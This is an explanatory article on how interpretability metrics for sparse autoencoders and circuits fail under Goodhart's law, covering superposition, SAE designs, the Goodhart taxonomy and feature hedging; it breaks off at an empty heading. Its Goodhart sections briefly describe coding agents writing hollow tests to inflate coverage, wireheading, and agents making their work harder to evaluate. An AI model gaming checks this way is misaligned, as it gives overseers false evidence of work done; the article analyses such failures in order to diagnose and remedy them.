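# Goodhart failures in sparse autoencoder and circuit faithfulness metrics

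## Sparse autoencoders, circuits and why they are judged by proxy scores

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour. Much of this work on language models produces sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or circuits. An SAE is a small extra network that breaks a model's internal state into simpler components, ideally ones a person can name. A circuit is a small part of the model that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers rank SAEs and circuits by numerical scores because nobody has the correct answers to check them against. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it, and researchers now routinely optimize for these scores.

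### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation. Interpreting each number, or neuron, as standing for one thing mostly fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts.

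Researchers therefore look instead for features, which are directions in activation space that the network itself uses to represent something. The further an activation extends along a feature's direction, the more strongly the thing it represents is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

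If all features sat at right angles to each other, a vector of 768 numbers could hold 768 of them. Superposition is the idea that networks hold many more by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which causes some interference between features. Elhage and colleagues showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a tiny network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare enough, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

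In the pentagon arrangement, five features are represented by arrows of length 1, each 72 degrees from the next. If feature 1 fires at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own arrow, 0.31 along each neighbouring arrow and −0.81 along each of the two far arrows. A small negative bias followed by a ReLU, the function that turns every negative number into zero, removes the false readings. But if features 1 and 3 both fire at strength 1, their arrows add up to one of length 0.62 that points exactly along feature 2, which is the same activation that feature 2 would produce by firing alone at strength 0.62. The network can still work well if features are rare, because two of them seldom fire together, but an observer who has only the activation can't tell which case produced it.

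Whether large language models work this way is still open. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what to generalize from their small networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. They point out that neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. They also note that methods like the SAE can find readable features where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not confirm the hypothesis.

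### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation x, turns it into a much longer list f of mostly zeros, and rebuilds x from that list:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second the decoder. Each entry of f is a latent. The encoder decides whether latent i fires and how strongly, the function σ sets most of the entries to zero, and column i of W_dec is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make the following loss small, on average, over a large sample of text:

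loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term of the SAE's training loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes having too many active latents, and its weight λ sets how much reconstruction error is traded for fewer active latents. Some designs add a third term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep f sparse. An L1 SAE uses a ReLU for σ and adds the sum of all latent values to the loss, so each active latent is penalized in proportion to its value. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each token. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so complex tokens can use more than k latents and simple ones fewer. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which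 learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero, and penalizes the number of active latents directly. The Matryoshka SAE, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025), takes its sparsity rule from one of the other designs (BatchTopK, on language models). It must reconstruct the activation from the first few latents alone, from a larger set containing them, and so on up to the full dictionary, which pushes general concepts into the early latents.

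The L1 penalty has a small Goodhart problem. Researchers want few active latents, but the count is hard to train on because a slight change to a weight usually leaves it unchanged. The L1 penalty uses the sum of the latent values instead. If the SAE halves every latent value and doubles the length of every decoder direction, the same latents fire and the reconstruction is identical, but the penalty falls by half. To prevent this, implementers hold the decoder directions at length 1 or, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each latent's value by the length of its direction before adding it to the penalty. Even with this fix, smaller latent values reduce the penalty, so the SAE learns to underestimate how strongly features are present. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid this by training on the count itself. They estimate how the *average* loss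 responds to a threshold, which is possible because the average changes smoothly.

Two numbers describe the finished SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

L0 = E[number of latents i with f_i(x) > 0]

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / (E‖x‖² − ‖E x‖²)

Here E means the average over a sample of tokens. An explained variance of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the mean activation would score 0. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. For a given design and number of latents, lowering L0 normally lowers explained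 variance, so comparing SAEs fairly requires both measures.

### Circuits and ablation

An SAE describes what is in an activation at one point in the model. To explain how the model gets from a prompt to an answer, researchers draw its computation as a graph. The nodes are either SAE latents or components such as attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each token. The edges show which node's output feeds which other node. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers hypothesize produces a particular behaviour.

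The induction circuit is the standard small example. Given a sequence like A B C A, many models predict B, because B followed A last time. Two attention heads are enough to produce this behavior. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. At the second A, a head in a later layer attends to the token marked as preceded by A, which is B, and copies it to the output.

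To test such a claim, a researcher breaks something and watches the output. Ablation means replacing a component's output with zero, with its mean, or with its value on another prompt, and letting the rest of the model run as usual. If M is some measure of the behaviour, for instance how far the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, then the effect of a set of components is

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with those components replaced)

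Researchers can ablate a circuit to test whether the behaviour needs it, or ablate everything outside the circuit to test whether the circuit is enough. Faithfulness scores usually measure the second, as how closely the model's output is preserved when only the circuit is left intact. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that a typical one explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. Models often have more than one way to reach the same answer, and components outside the circuit may handle unusual cases.

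### No answer key

An SAE is meant to learn a dictionary whose latents are the features a model uses, and circuit research tries to find the mechanism the model runs. Nobody knows the true features or mechanisms of any large language model, so no score measures how close an SAE or circuit comes to them. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their training loss "is only a proxy for what we actually care about", which was interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. They found the proxy useful because low loss tended to go with interpretable features, but they had little confidence that it was the best one.

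An SAE could get the best possible scores on proxies such as sparsity and reconstruction and still explain nothing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), the paper behind the standard suite of SAE tests, describes an extreme case in which an SAE has infinitely many latents and an L0 of 1. It could assign a separate latent to every activation it receives and reconstruct each one perfectly. Its latents would then amount to a list of every activation, which is no easier to understand than the activations themselves.

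The pentagon example has a subtler problem, because one activation had two explanations, feature 2 alone or features 1 and 3 together. A sparsity penalty will favour the single feature whether or not it was the one that fired. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data do not determine which dictionary produced them. Barez and colleagues note that recovery guarantees exist when feature directions overlap little, but that heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in language models. They also report that SAEs of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points, often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent, clear features are more likely to recur than rare ones. If two dictionaries differ, the model uses at most one of them, and their scores may well not show which.

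Faithfulness scores for circuits are also proxies. A high score covers only the output measure, prompts and replacement values used in the test, and another subgraph may preserve the output equally well.

This uncertainty matters more because researchers use the scores to decide what to build next, not only to describe finished work. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes a cycle in which someone changes a penalty or an activation function, the new SAE scores best on the proxies, and later work builds on it. The small gains add up if the proxies rank SAEs correctly; otherwise, researchers put their effort into changes that only look better and miss real improvements.

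### Synthetic models with known features

One way to avoid relying on proxy scores is to generate data whose true features are known in advance. Elhage's five-feature network did this, and many later experiments were similarly small, with fewer than ten independent features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) works at a larger scale. Its standard configuration, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 features per dimension. It uses a procedure to generate artificial activations instead of taking them from a language model.

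The procedure starts by drawing which features fire. Each has its own base rate, from 40 per cent of samples for the commonest down to 0.05 per cent for the rarest, and a shared random component makes some features tend to fire together. Next comes a hierarchy. The designers arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, with four children under each parent and three levels below the root. A child can fire only when its parent does, and siblings never fire together, much as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and a dog is not also a bird. Each firing feature then gets a random strength c, and the artificial activation is the weighted sum of the feature directions d plus a constant vector b:

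a = Σ c_i d_i + b

Each sample is a sum of active features, about 34 on average. The SAE trains on 200 million samples and is not given the features' directions. It has only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that an SAE on a real language model always has fewer latents than the model has features. The best it can reasonably do is learn the 4,096 most frequent features.

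Because the directions are known, two scores can compare the SAE with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) asks whether the latents point the right way. An algorithm pairs latents with true features one to one, choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity, and MCC is the average over the pairs:

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |w_j · d_i|

L is the number of latents, N is the number of features, and w_j is the decoder direction of latent j. All the vectors have length 1, so each product is a cosine, equal to 1 for a perfect match. The scale effectively starts at roughly 0.15, because that is the cosine between a random direction and the nearest feature when there are this many features in 768 dimensions.

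Firing F1 asks whether the latents fire at the right moments. It takes each latent's closest true feature and computes precision (of the times the latent fired, how often was the feature present?) and recall (of the times the feature was present, how often did the latent fire?), then combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is the average over all latents. A latent with exactly the right direction but too high a threshold will score well on MCC and badly on F1, because it misses weaker occurrences of its feature. To check the scale, Chanin built an oracle by hand, with the first 4,096 true directions as its decoder and the true feature strengths as its encoder output. It scores 1.0 on both metrics. No SAE trained on the benchmark has achieved a perfect score.

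These results apply to a real model only to the extent that the synthetic data resembles it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list several differences. Every feature in their data is a linear direction by construction, but some concepts in real networks may not be. The correlations and hierarchies among features are simplified. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how tightly it packs them, so the right settings are unknown. Real networks may also have properties that the designers didn't think to include.

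They nonetheless defend the benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE design that fails on data built from linear features is unlikely to work on a language model. This argument seems right about linearity but less secure about superposition. They measure how tightly features are packed by finding each feature's largest cosine similarity with any other feature, then averaging these values. The average for SynthSAEBench-16k is about 0.15, which they estimate matches a billion features in a model the size of Google's Gemma-2-2B. But interference falls as activations get wider. They calculate that even ten trillion features would average below 0.1 in a 6,000-dimensional activation. An SAE could therefore fail on the synthetic data because of crowding that a larger model does not have.

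The artificial activations cannot be used to test scores for written descriptions of latents, because they do not come from text that a description could be about. They cannot be used to test circuit scores either, because no later layers turn them into behaviour, so there is no circuit to find. For circuits, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to InterpBench, a separate set of partly synthetic transformers.

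## Four ways a score separates from what it is meant to measure

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the Bank of England gave up direct limits on bank lending, partly because one of its economists, Charles Goodhart, had found a stable relationship between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held. If that relationship lasted, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone. The relationship broke down within a couple of years, and Goodhart later attributed much of the breakdown to the new policy itself, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by paying more interest. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984, a reprint of a 1975 paper), he concluded that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be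 a good measure", appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities.

Neither wording explains why the regularity collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that Garrabrant had introduced in an earlier post: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the formulas here, M is the proxy and V is the goal. A candidate is anything scored, such as an SAE or a circuit. Researchers choose or build candidates with high M because they want high V.

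### Regressional Goodhart

The simplest case is a score with noise in it, M = V + X, where the noise X has nothing to do with quality. Choosing candidates for high M favours high V, but it favours high X as well. Suppose V and X are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected quality of a candidate that scores m is then

E[V | M = m] = m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = m / 2

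A candidate that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If a researcher picks the top scorer out of 100 candidates, its score will average about 3.5 and its quality about 1.8. The quality of the best candidate in the hundred will average about 2.5.

Picking the top scorer is still sensible, because a candidate scoring 3 is better on average than one scoring 2, but it is a mistake to assume that the candidate's true value is 3. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but a team chosen this way will be less skilled than someone would expect from its height. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as the most fundamental because every inexact measure has it.

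### Extremal Goodhart

In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks the goal in the range where people checked it, but not beyond it. For example, quality V might equal the score M up to M = 3 and equal 6 − M above that. Raising the score from 2 to 3 then raises quality from 2 to 3, but raising the score further to 5 lowers quality to 1.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The first is a change of regime, where the relationship between the score and what it measures is different at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so the damage is worse than the reading would normally suggest. The second is an approximation that works for ordinary cases but fails at the extremes. Suppose the true quality V depends on the score M as V = M − M²/10. Among candidates scoring between 0 and 1, V and M never differ by more than 0.1, so a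 researcher could reasonably conclude that they are equal. But quality peaks at 2.5 when M is 5 and falls back to 0 when M is 10, which would be hard to predict from data in the ordinary range.

### Causal Goodhart

Two quantities can be correlated without either one causing the other. Suppose a shared cause C drives both the score and the quality:

M = C + e₁

V = C + e₂

Suppose C and the two errors are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If a researcher searches for a candidate that scores 3, its expected quality is 1.5, as in the regressional example. If the researcher instead takes a candidate that scores 0 and raises its score to 3 without changing C, its expected quality is still 0. Failures of this kind depend on what the optimizer does to the candidate, as well as on how M and V are related.

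Manheim and Garrabrant call this case metric manipulation, and their example is a teacher who changes students' grades. Their diagrams also cover interventions earlier in the causal chain. If the teacher corrected the students' answers before marking them, the grades would rise through the usual process, but the students would have learned nothing more. Setting C to a high value is less harmful because M and V both rise. Any remaining differences in M then come from e₁ alone, so selecting on them does not increase V.

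### Adversarial Goodhart

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal, W. In the story of the cobra effect, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras to kill.

An agent can also exploit a score without altering it. In a model from Manheim and Garrabrant, the score is M = V + X, where V is the value the score is meant to measure and X is error. The agent wants high W and, knowing how the score is built, lets through only candidates for which W × X is large. Suppose two candidates get through, both with V = 0. One has X = 2 and W = 2, and the other has X = −2 and W = −2. Anyone selecting on M will choose the first candidate, which also has the higher W.

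In the adversarial case, the agent may exploit noise, extreme values or causal manipulation, so "adversarial" describes who causes the failure, while the other three labels describe how it happens. An optimizer that only looks for high M is not a second agent, however hard it searches. *Embedded Agency* cautions, though, that a rich enough search space will contain some candidates that behave strategically. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that a capable agent may go beyond gaming a fixed evaluation and produce work that is harder to evaluate accurately. The score would then become a worse measure as the agent improved.

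### Three tests

The simple models of regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart predict different results in three tests. The first, remeasuring, is scoring the same candidate again with fresh randomness, such as a new sample of text. The second, raising the pressure, is optimizing harder in small steps while measuring V. The third, a bypass, is making a change that raises the score but cannot affect the goal.

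| | Remeasure | Raise the pressure | Try a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Score falls back, from 3 to 1.5 | V keeps rising, half as fast as M | None exists, as nobody controls the noise |
| Extremal | Score stays at 3 | V rises, then falls | None exists, as V changes whenever M does |
| Causal | Score stays at 3 | V stays flat | M rises and V does not |

Adversarial Goodhart has no row in the table because an agent can produce any of these patterns, so identifying it requires looking for the agent.

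Repeating a measurement only reveals noise that varies between measurements. Measuring a basketball player twice gives the same height, but height is still an imperfect guide to skill. Finding an error that repeats requires a different measure whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

Raising the pressure is harder because it requires a way to measure V. Synthetic data provide one, but elsewhere researchers need a slower or more expensive stand-in for V. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between proxy reward and true reward over a moving window of training. A correlation near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards 0 or below is a warning sign. But correlations usually shrink when the range of scores narrows, as *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* points out. If every candidate late in training scores between 2.9 and 3.1, the correlation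 will be low even when V still averages half of M. It is safer to track the average of V itself.

A turning point in V does not prove that the failure is extremal either, because rare, very large errors can produce one. Suppose quality is either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and the score equals quality 99 per cent of the time. The other 1 per cent of the time, a glitch adds an amount drawn uniformly from between 10 and 100. Candidates scoring at least 0.5 have an average quality of 0.98, but those scoring at least 50 have an average of only 0.02, because their scores come almost entirely from the glitch.

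*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed enough (huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution), raising the score threshold far enough brings expected quality back to the average of all candidates. If the tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit instead. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise finds that the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal determines whether over-optimizing is merely useless (weak Goodhart) or harmful (strong Goodhart).

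Heavy tails are not inevitable. When Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models (networks that score a language model's responses), the scores looked mostly light-tailed. However, the light-tailed guarantee requires errors to be independent of quality, and they thought the errors probably were not. It helps to remeasure a turning point before interpreting it, because a glitch will usually vanish on the second measurement and an extremal failure will remain.

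The rescaling trick that lowers an SAE's L1 penalty is a bypass. A successful bypass shows that someone could raise the score this way, but a particular candidate may have reached a high score without it. Researchers can check by comparing candidates they optimized for the score with candidates that reached the same score without such optimization. In the shared-cause example, the expected quality at a score of 3 was 0 when the researcher manipulated the score and 1.5 when the researcher found a candidate that already had it.

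### A case that looks both extremal and causal

Coding agents are a harder case. Let M be test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, and let V be how well the tests catch bugs. An agent told to maximize coverage may write hollow tests, which run the code but check nothing. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the four labels to coding agents, gives trivially passing tests as its example of extremal Goodhart and puts 2,243 recorded runs with hollow implementations under the same label. Its example of causal Goodhart, a language model that writes passing unit tests without the development effort that normally goes with them, is nearly the same behaviour.

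Running the tests again gives the same coverage, so noise is not the explanation. The failure looks extremal, because raising the coverage target could well produce a turning point. With a target of 60 per cent, an agent may write real tests for the easy parts of the program. At 100 per cent, hollow tests are the easiest way to cover the hard-to-reach lines, and they may start to replace real ones. But the score can also be bypassed, since anyone can add hollow tests by hand and raise coverage without catching any more bugs.

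To tell whether the failure is causal or extremal, one can try the bypass at an ordinary score. Hollow tests raise coverage from 20 to 50 per cent as easily as from 80 to 100, so the failure is causal and does not depend on extreme values. The high target only affects when the agent starts using the bypass. Capping the target at 80 per cent would fix a purely extremal failure, but here a cap works only until some agent finds that hollow tests take less effort at 50 per cent too. A lasting fix has to change the score, for instance by planting bugs in the program and counting how many the tests catch.

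Wireheading, in which an AI system takes control of its own reward signal, is an older example of the same difficulty. *Embedded Agency* suggests that it might be extremal, because only extremely high-scoring actions tamper with the signal. It might also be causal, because tampering breaks the link between reward and the desired behaviour, or a fifth type. Wireheading is causal under the rule of trying the bypass at an ordinary score, because one unearned press of a reward button raises the reward and achieves nothing else. This is true even if only a powerful optimizer would ever reach the button.

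### Do the types overlap?

Cases like these raise doubts about whether the four types are separate. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves write that the forms "often occur together". *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* notes that some types have statistical definitions while the adversarial type depends on agents, which makes it hard to show that the list is complete and free of overlaps. In the discussion under *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a reader doubted that Goodhart effects separate neatly. The author replied that part of regressional Goodhart does, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

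The best reply draws on a rival classification in Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, which sorts failures by what the optimizer got wrong about the causes at work. A structural error is a mistake about which quantities influence which others, and a functional error is a mistake about the shape of that influence. Causal Goodhart is a structural error, and extremal Goodhart is a special case of a functional error. Someone can easily make both errors about the same score, and correcting one leaves the other in place. The definitions can therefore be distinct even when one case fits both.

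This reply works less well for regressional Goodhart. Mateusz models its "noise" as a direct connection from the intervention to the measure, which makes it resemble a causal bypass. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law, because a measure that stays equally imperfect has not collapsed. That argument is right for normal noise, where V averages half of M at every score, but wrong for heavy-tailed noise, where the relationship between V and M does collapse.

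The distinctions are still useful because the remedies differ. For regressional Goodhart with normal noise, discounting the score is enough, such as treating a 3 as a 1.5. For extremal Goodhart, *Embedded Agency* describes one remedy called quantilization, which means choosing at random from the top fraction f of a trusted set of candidates instead of taking the best one. If the average error across the trusted set is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With c = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 when choosing from the top 10 per cent and 1 when choosing from the top 1 per cent. The guarantee covers only candidates from the trusted set, so it does not protect against an optimizer that builds new candidates around a bypass.

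## The sparsity–reconstruction frontier

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting explained variance against L0. They train several SAEs of each design, from very sparse to fairly dense, and plot them as a curve, which normally rises with L0. The frontier is the upper edge of all the curves, which is the best reconstruction achieved at each level of sparsity. Researchers count a new design as an improvement if its curve lies above the old ones. Karvonen and colleagues report that this comparison guided most of the changes to SAE design since the original ReLU version. Some papers replace explained variance with the loss-recovered score, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction.

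The plot rests on the premise that, of two SAEs with equal error, the sparser one has found truer features. There is good reason to believe this, because if an activation is a sum of 11 features, an SAE that has learned those 11 directions can rebuild it with 11 active latents. An SAE with the wrong directions will usually need more latents to reach the same error. But the argument assumes that the SAE has a latent for every feature, that enough latents can fire at once, and that training finds the true directions.

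### Why the plot needs both axes

Reconstruction means little without sparsity. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 L1-penalised SAEs on synthetic activations built from 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with an average of at most about 8 active at a time. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but none learned the full set of features. Only 0.4 per cent of features had their own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Training for twice as long made almost no difference at the one setting where Plascencia tried it.

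These SAEs had between 75 and 123 latents active per sample, which is more than the number of dimensions. With that many active latents, almost any set of directions can reconstruct almost any activation. On the frontier plot, the high L0 would correctly count against all 200 SAEs.

Sparsity can also greatly improve feature recovery. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a small network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. TopK SAEs with about 4 active latents learned all 22 in each of three runs, but those with 13 active latents learned only 11 per cent. L1 SAEs with 11 to 15 active latents learned 15 to 23 per cent, even though their reconstruction error was ten times larger. At similar sparsity, much lower reconstruction error therefore did not improve feature recovery, at least with this many active latents.

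### Hedging

An SAE with too few latents can improve its reconstruction by making its latents less accurate. Suppose one feature stands for "dog" and another for "golden retriever", and their directions, d and r, are orthogonal unit vectors. The activation is d on the 10 per cent of tokens where the text mentions some other kind of dog, d + r on another 10 per cent where it mentions a golden retriever, and zero on the rest. The SAE has a single latent and no offsets. The latent's value is the projection of the activation onto the latent's direction, which gives the smallest error.

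Ideally, the latent would point along d. It would then rebuild d perfectly but rebuild d + r as d, leaving a squared error of 1. The average squared error over all tokens would be 0.1 × 1 = 0.10.

Now tilt the latent by an angle θ towards r. The squared error on d rises from 0 to sin²θ, because the latent no longer points exactly along d. But the latent now captures part of r, so the squared error on d + r falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ. The average becomes

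error(θ) = 0.1 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

This is smallest when tan 2θ = 2, which gives an angle of about 32 degrees.

| | Pure latent | Tilted latent |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on other dogs | 0 | 0.28 |
| Squared error on golden retrievers | 1 | 0.11 |
| Average squared error | 0.100 | 0.038 |
| L0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Explained variance | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Cosine with the "dog" feature | 1 | 0.85 |

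The tilted latent scores much better on a frontier plot, with the same L0 and much higher explained variance. But it is a worse "dog" latent. It has a cosine of 0.53 with "golden retriever", and its value is 1.38 for golden retrievers but only 0.85 for other dogs. Training favours a latent that gets both features partly right because squared error penalizes one large miss more than several small ones.

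Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this effect and studied it in SAEs with one latent and two features. When one feature implied the other, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", a sparsity penalty did not remove the tilt, because tilting the latent does not make it fire more often and so adds nothing to penalize. When the features were correlated but each sometimes fired alone, a strong enough penalty removed the tilt. When the features tended to avoid each other, the latent picked up a negative amount of the missing feature, and the penalty made no difference.

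Adding a second latent fixes hedging between features that are only correlated. When one feature implies the other, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", adding a second latent tends to replace hedging with absorption, where the "dog" latent stops firing on golden retrievers.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part and shift along the new latent's direction. They compared each extended SAE with an unextended copy trained on the same text, and subtracted the shift they would expect along 64 random directions. Hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even those with 65,536 latents had some. Hedging is likely to be common, since a language model probably has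 many more features than any SAE has latents.

### What happens when L0 is too low

Hedging can also occur when an SAE has a latent for every feature but cannot use enough of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data with five orthogonal features, each firing 40 per cent of the time, so two were active on average. One feature tended to fire with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. They then initialized a second SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from the solution, and the latents for those four features each picked up some of the fifth.

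When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the four latents picked up a negative amount instead. This could affect many latents in a language model, because most pairs of topics rarely appear together. They give the example of a "French poetry" latent that contains a small negative amount of "Harry Potter".

They repeated the experiment with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. With an L0 of 18 it still learned many of them, but with an L0 of 5 every latent mixed features together. To find out why, they built another SAE by hand from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the handmade one. Anyone using a frontier plot to choose between them would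 therefore pick the trained SAE, even though the handmade one has the correct features.

The plot is misleading in this way only when L0 is below its true value. At an L0 of 11, training found the handmade SAE's features. But nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so researchers cannot tell which part of the plot to trust.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating the right L0 from the decoder directions. Most features are absent from any given token, so a latent that matches one feature should have almost no overlap with a typical activation. A mixed latent will overlap with the activation whenever any of its ingredients is present. Their measure takes a batch of B activations x, computes the overlap of each one with every decoder direction w, and sorts the results from largest to smallest:

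s_n = the (n × B)-th largest value of w_j · (x_i − b_dec)

The rank n should be well above the number of latents that ought to be active, and setting it to about half the total number of latents worked well. A low s_n then suggests that the inactive latents are clean. On the data with 50 features, s_n was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value. A simpler measure, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, was also lowest at that L0.

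On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, s_n was lowest for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 200 to 250. SAEs with an L0 around this range also did best on probing tests, which check whether a few latents can identify a known concept. The agreement is encouraging because probing uses human labels and s_n does not. Most of the public SAEs surveyed had an L0 below 100, so many may be too sparse.

The estimate is best treated as rough. The measure rises sharply when L0 is too low but is sometimes nearly flat when L0 is too high. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma-2-2B seemed cleaner than at 200 while others seemed more mixed, so different latents may need different L0 values. The tests also covered only a few layers of two models.

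The new measures are also proxies, and at least one, the average pairwise cosine between latents, would be unsafe to optimize. Fifty latents at right angles to each other would score zero even if none of them matched a true feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 during training to minimize s_n, which worked very well on artificial data but needed extensive tuning on language models. They also found that starting with L0 too low does lasting damage. An SAE that began with an L0 of 2 and rose to 11 never fully recovered, while one that began at 20 and fell to 11 learned the correct features.

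### Recovery with enough latents and the right L0

If too few latents and too low an L0 were the only problems, an SAE without either should recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active, and they fired independently, which removes the correlations that drive hedging. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match.

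In one version of the test, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK SAEs recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times rarer than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three each recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. The four designs would be roughly tied on a frontier plot, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as each of the others.

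The 7 to 9 per cent figure makes recovery look worse than it was, because it weights every feature equally. With the firing rates that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all firings. An SAE that learned only those features would have learned much of what there was to reconstruct. Unequal firing rates cannot explain the results in the version with equally common features, where three designs recovered almost none of the features but still explained two-thirds of the variance.

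An SAE with the true directions and the right latent values would explain all of the variance in this data, so a careful researcher would see from a score of 71 per cent that something was missing. But nobody knows what score is attainable on a language model. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, and researchers took them seriously.

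It is unclear why TopK did so much better. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions, whereas BatchTopK and JumpReLU only control the average. They found no similar advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where TopK SAEs scored about as close to partly random baselines as the other designs did. They concluded that TopK's success was probably an artefact of the simplified data.

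The data was also unusually crowded. In 100 dimensions, 3,200 random directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.36 with their nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench-16k. Crowding may explain why three designs failed, but it did not make the task impossible, since TopK almost completely solved one version.

### Do better SAEs rank higher?

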